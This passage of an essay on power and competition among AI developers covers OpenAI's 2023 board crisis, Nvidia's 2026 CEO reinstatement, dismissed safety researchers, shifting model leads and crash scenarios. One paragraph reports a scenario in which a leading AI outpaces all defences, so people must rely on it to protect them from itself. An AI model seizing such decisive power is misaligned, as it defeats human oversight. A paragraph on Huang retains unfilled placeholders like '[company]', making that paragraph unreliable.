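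OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders, and not people harmed by an AI model, can sue to enforce that balance. They need a minimum stake, which for a listed company is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### Altman's dismissal in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board was in a very strong legal position to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had full control of the company, no shareholder could outvote it, and Altman owned no shares. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

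Staff and suppliers had the power that shareholders lacked. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to accept. If they had left, the board would have controlled very little. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned.

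The two sides still disagree about whether Sam Altman deserved to be fired from OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct didn't require dismissal. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or finances.

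The old board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave staff almost no explanation and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, so the case doesn't prove that Altman couldn't be removed.

### Huang's resignation and return in 2026

Nvidia is a more useful test because it is an ordinary listed company with one vote per share. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, was only its fourth-largest shareholder, with about 3.61%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

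On [date], the chief executive of [company] admitted to an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, and no public evidence shows that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at [cloud company], which the Justice Department is investigating over possible breaches of export controls. The board opened an independent investigation and said it had confidence in him. Three days later, after reports of another affair with an executive who reported to him, it accepted his resignation (*[source 1]*). The board had been preparing to oust him, according to *[source 2]*.

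On 17 November, Huang offered to return. That evening the board's new chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. On 23 November, the board unanimously reinstated him.

Between Huang's departure and reinstatement, investors sold Nvidia's shares heavily, and Musk and many other technology founders campaigned for his return. President Trump pressed for it too, and said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia said that talks with Huang had satisfied the board about his candour, and that senior officials' input had made it confident he posed no security risk. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President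 JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

No one can say how much each kind of pressure mattered, and Trump has reasons to exaggerate his part. But Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its best chips, so its directors had reason to listen to him.

Refusing to reinstate Huang would also have meant giving up a very large gain for shareholders. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on the news of his return, a rise of about $41 a share. With roughly 24 billion shares, that added about $1 trillion to the company's value. According to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by 5%. Part of the jump may have come from the end of the uncertainty, or from evidence that Nvidia had the president's favour, rather than from Huang's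 skill. Even so, few directors would want to explain to pension savers why they had turned down such a gain.

Although the board reversed its decision, it kept Jones as chairman, a post that hadn't existed before the scandal. Nvidia has also set up a committee of independent directors to watch exports and national security, and is looking for a chief compliance officer. The independent investigation continues. But *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (CBS News) quotes governance experts who thought the reversal had damaged the board's credibility. If the directors had to confront Huang again, he would know that they had backed down before.

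Congress has continued to ask questions. At the hearing, Huang said he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wants to subpoena the directors about what they knew. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

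The scandal was about personal conduct and candour, not a failed business decision. Nvidia had just reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Investors might have been happy to see Huang go if he had lost them money.

Investors have forced out founders who held most of the votes in their companies. Adam Neumann controlled the office-rental company WeWork through special shares, but he stepped down as chief executive in September 2019 after investors refused to buy its stock at a price near the one he wanted. The company was running out of cash and couldn't raise more with him in charge. He still left with a package worth up to $1.7 billion.

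So a founder protected by voting control can still be forced out when the company needs money, and a founder without that protection can be reinstated when people fear losing money. This should reassure OpenAI's shareholders more than Meta's, because Meta can pay for its mistakes with advertising revenue. Investors have a strong reason to remove a chief executive who wastes their capital, but little reason to remove one whose profitable models put outsiders at risk.

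### Staff who object

Employees are often the first to know about that second kind of decision. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed how much power they have when nearly all of them want the same thing. An employee who disagrees with the chief executive alone, or with only a few colleagues, has much less power.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In an Associated Press report that covered both sides, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

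The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company has to be able to protect secrets, especially ones that could help somebody steal or misuse a model. But whoever is right, colleagues who aren't sure what they can share will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

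Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it, and Altman said he was embarrassed.

A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act on them. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who reported the same risk to one might have no protection.

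## Whether leading positions in AI last

A founder whom nobody can fire may still lose her customers. If AI developers that make bad decisions soon fall behind, it matters less that only a few companies lead at any one time, because those companies will soon be replaced. The case for concentrated capital depends on something like this being true. Schumpeter accepted large profits because he expected new rivals to take them away eventually. If the leaders stay ahead whatever they do, people who worry about entrenchment have the stronger case.

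Developers lose their lead for only some kinds of mistakes, though. Customers, like investors, have little reason to leave a developer whose models are excellent but endanger other people, and they may well leave one that delays a model to make it safer.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and July 2026 the top position changed hands 17 times, and the typical model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

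In some of those changes, a company beat its own earlier model. The visualisation group Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one developer to another. In June 2026 Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for a couple of years.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind. The lags below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

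| Date of estimate | What the tests measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The last two rows cover narrower skills, so they don't show that the overall lag has nearly doubled. But Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, think their estimate is probably too low, because developers don't release some of their best models.

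For everyday work, a lag of half a year may not matter much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that two open Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. Customers who can cheaply get a model as good as the best one from six months ago have some protection against a dominant supplier, but a bank relying on that model has less protection against hackers who use the best current one.

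Customers have also moved between the leaders. At the end of 2023, 69% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reproduces a chart of that market in which Anthropic is one of the "others". Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold annually since reaching $1 billion a year, while OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold annually since reaching the same level. At those rates, a company a third of its rival's size would catch up in about a year.

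By May, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with revenue running at nearly twice OpenAI's rate of about $25 billion a year, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Are Both Racing to IPO*. Park also puts Anthropic slightly ahead among business customers in the first quarter, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%. Several large customers told reporters that they avoid long commitments so they can switch again (Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026)).

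Anthropic managed this even though Epoch AI estimates that it almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. This is good evidence that having the most computing power doesn't guarantee a company the lead.

Other developers have risen and fallen quickly. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a top-three model within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. By 2026 xAI's owner was renting computing power to Anthropic. Meta ranked fifth in September 2024 and had fallen about a year and a half behind by February 2026. In April its new model, Muse Spark, came within three points of the best score on Epoch AI's index. Meta could fund a second attempt from its advertising business, but a start-up might not have had the money for one.

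Large companies have taken on the people and technology of several AI start-ups without formally buying the companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy".

### Why leaders might stay ahead

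Korinek and Vipra explain why such a lively market could still end up with very few companies. Training a large general-purpose model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each extra answer costs little. If training costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $50, a developer with 100 million customers spends an average of $150 per customer, while one with 20 million spends $550. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a large developer can spread its training costs over many industries.

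Rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market can support if they grow faster than the revenue left after running the models. Suppose this revenue is $120 billion a year across all developers, and each developer has to spend $20 billion a year on training. The market can then support six developers. If training costs quadruple every year while the revenue doubles, the market can support three developers after one year and only one after two. If the revenue also quadruples, it can still support six.

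Korinek and Vipra didn't know whether spending on computing or revenue would grow faster. At Anthropic, at least, revenue has. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, while its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period in 2025. But this is one successful company's revenue, not the whole market's, and some of the growth came from taking business from rivals.

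Competition can itself lead to concentration. If several developers sell nearly identical models, each has a reason to undercut the others until prices barely cover the cost of running the models, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this in 2024 and compared it to the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money for years in the hope of being the one that survived and could raise prices.

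The comparison with platforms has limits. A social network is more useful when your friends join it, but ChatGPT is about as useful to you however many other people use it. Developers learn from their users' data, but this isn't the main source of improvement, and a follower can catch up if each additional piece of data helps less than the last. The market can also change quickly. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, in September 2023, described OpenAI as having a large technological lead. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4.

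It would be harder for 14 companies to do that now. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A newcomer would need about $40 billion to match that rate for a year, nearly four times what OpenAI had secured by December in its latest funding round. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would struggle to pay for that much computing out of revenue.

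Costs probably can't keep rising at this pace. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks greatly accelerating the production of computing power would require dramatic changes in the economy. A slowdown could give followers time to catch up, but the companies that already had the most chips would keep them.

Those companies have been much harder to displace than the model developers. While Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI, the combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google hardly changed. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar thinks they have an advantage that earlier infrastructure owners lacked. A cloud company can see which of its customers' AI products are heavily used and may already sell competing software, whereas a railroad couldn't easily tell which farms were most profitable and didn't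 know how to run a farm.

The legal article *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) argues that the AI industry is highly innovative even with few companies, that some monopoly power may be necessary to reward innovation, and that breaking up the industry could lead to higher prices and worse products in the long run. This is a fair response to concerns about prices, but it is less useful for concerns about power, because an innovative monopoly can still be impossible to remove.

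### When a few months could be decisive

Cotra thinks the close race shown in the rankings could end abruptly if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger difference in ability.

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, with the second three months behind. The gap between them is whatever the leader gained in the last three months, which is roughly

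gap in ability = speed of progress × lead in time

If progress is steady, the gap stays the same. If the speed doubles every three months, so does the gap.

| Months from now | Gap if progress is steady | Gap if its speed doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 4 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 4 points | 16 points |
| 9 | 4 points | 32 points |
| 12 | 4 points | 64 points |

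On Epoch AI's index, 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After a year of doubling, the gap would be eight times as large, although the follower would still be three months behind. Most comparisons measure leads in months, so they could show no change while the gap in capability grew.

How decisive a lead would be depends on how long AI takes to go from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing them. If that took two years, a company with a three-month lead would be an eighth of the way through when its rival started. If it took three months, the company would already have finished. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matched human researchers would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. She adds that human institutions and all other AI systems might then be unable to defend against it, so people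 might have to rely on the same AI, Claude in her example, to protect them from itself.

Korinek and Vipra describe a similar loop, in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. They add that this widens the developer's lead only if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. If each advance takes twice as much research as the last, and AI doubles the amount of research, progress stays steady and so does the gap.

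The evidence so far doesn't settle whether that condition holds. Epoch AI reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. But this measures how much they use AI, not how much faster their research goes, and they may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The leader's head start could also shrink, because followers read published research, hire the leader's staff and train their own models on the answers that the leader's models give.

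A leading AI developer can keep its best model to itself, which leaves rivals with no product to learn from and outsiders with no way to test how far ahead it is. Cotra suggests requiring developers to sell any model they use internally. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An independent party would have to check that developers follow both rules.

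The first rule would limit secret leads, but it conflicts with the case for holding back dangerous models. A developer that learned that its new model could help people build weapons would have to stop using it or sell it to everyone. A narrower version might give access only to approved rivals and government testers. Cotra also considers trying to keep several companies level, but worries that a closer race would leave them less time for safety work.

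### What a crash would do

A financial crash could change the leaders much faster than competition does. In 1873 the American banker Jay Cooke's bank failed after lending heavily to a new railroad. The crash bankrupted more than 100 railroads and began a five-year depression (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). But Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecoms regulator, warns that a similar bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler, 2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*).

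The railroads did become very concentrated. By the early 1900s, according to Kshirsagar, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track. But this took about thirty years and a second panic, in 1893. The winners also weren't simply the leaders of the 1870s. Cooke had been one of the most famous financiers in America, but J.P. Morgan was the one who later combined bankrupt lines. The railroads are therefore better evidence that crashes concentrate an industry than that they protect its leaders.

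More optimistic writers expect a crash to help newcomers by leaving useful equipment behind. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Guys Didn’t Need to Sell AI So Hard* points out that chips, data centres and models would survive a bust, as railways and fibre-optic cables did. Many telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2000, but much of the fibre they laid is still in use. Online shops and video services used it to grow without having to pay for its construction.

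Kshirsagar doubts that AI would repeat this, because railroad track lasted for decades, while he estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years. He expects that only companies with huge, steady cash flows, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, will be able to afford to keep replacing them.

He probably goes too far in calling old chips nearly worthless, because whether they are worth buying depends on the price. Suppose new chips do four times as much work per dollar as three-year-old ones did when they were new. Someone who buys the old ones for a tenth of their original price gets 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as she would from new chips, though she will pay more for electricity. That could be a bargain for a university or a start-up that runs open models, but it wouldn't let them compete in training frontier models with companies that have hundreds of thousands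 of the latest chips.

Data centre buildings and their power connections last much longer. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects a bust like the one in fibre to leave investors with huge losses and let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. The data centres would then have new owners, but their tenants might still be the same few AI companies.

A dominant company can also outbid a newcomer for a failing rival. Suppose the rival's business would be worth $50 billion to a newcomer that kept competing. A dominant company could earn the same amount, plus perhaps another $30 billion from facing less competition, so it could pay up to $80 billion. American merger law normally lets regulators block such a deal, but they are more lenient if the rival would otherwise collapse and nobody else has made a reasonable offer. Regulators who wanted to prevent what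 Wheeler fears could insist on a longer search for another buyer, even if that buyer would pay creditors less.

Whether a company could afford to buy in a crash depends on where its money comes from. An analyst quoted by Fast Company thinks that developers rapidly spending billions, including OpenAI, look financially vulnerable, and that Google is better placed because it has its own chips, its own data and a profitable cloud business. A crash could therefore reverse many of the recent changes in which companies lead, by removing the independent developers that had overtaken larger companies.

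Open-weight models might be the most valuable thing a crash would leave for newcomers. They don't wear out, and nobody can buy up all the copies. Kshirsagar sees them as the main hope for spreading AI's benefits, and suggests that governments support them with public computing power. But someone would still have to pay to train the next ones. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a bust could speed up China's rise. That would replace some of today's leaders, but it might not make the industry less concentrated.

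### New leaders, same owners

When a new company takes the lead in AI, the people behind the old leader don't always lose power or money. Suppose a fund owns 2% of each of three rival developers, and each is worth $1 trillion. If the first loses half its value and the second gains the same amount, the fund's holdings are still worth $60 billion, so it has no reason to care which company lost value.

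Large technology companies and their leaders are similarly protected when their AI models lose to competitors. Google loses a sale when a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, but it owns part of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI but also has Anthropic as a customer, so he profits from a rival's success. Zuckerberg kept control of Meta while its models fell behind and then recovered. When Inflection gave up competing, its co-founders got jobs at Microsoft.

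The newcomers often come from the same small group as the leaders they challenge. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. People who disagree with a leader can still leave and beat him, which matters for accountability. But these founders also needed rich backers, and Anthropic's included Google and Amazon.

Being overtaken does a company little financial harm while the whole market is growing. OpenAI lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic in 2026, but its valuation kept rising. Park puts OpenAI's private valuation that summer at $852 billion, and by December the company was seeking investment at $1.25 trillion. If it gets that price, its existing shareholders will have become much richer that year, and Altman will still be running the company.
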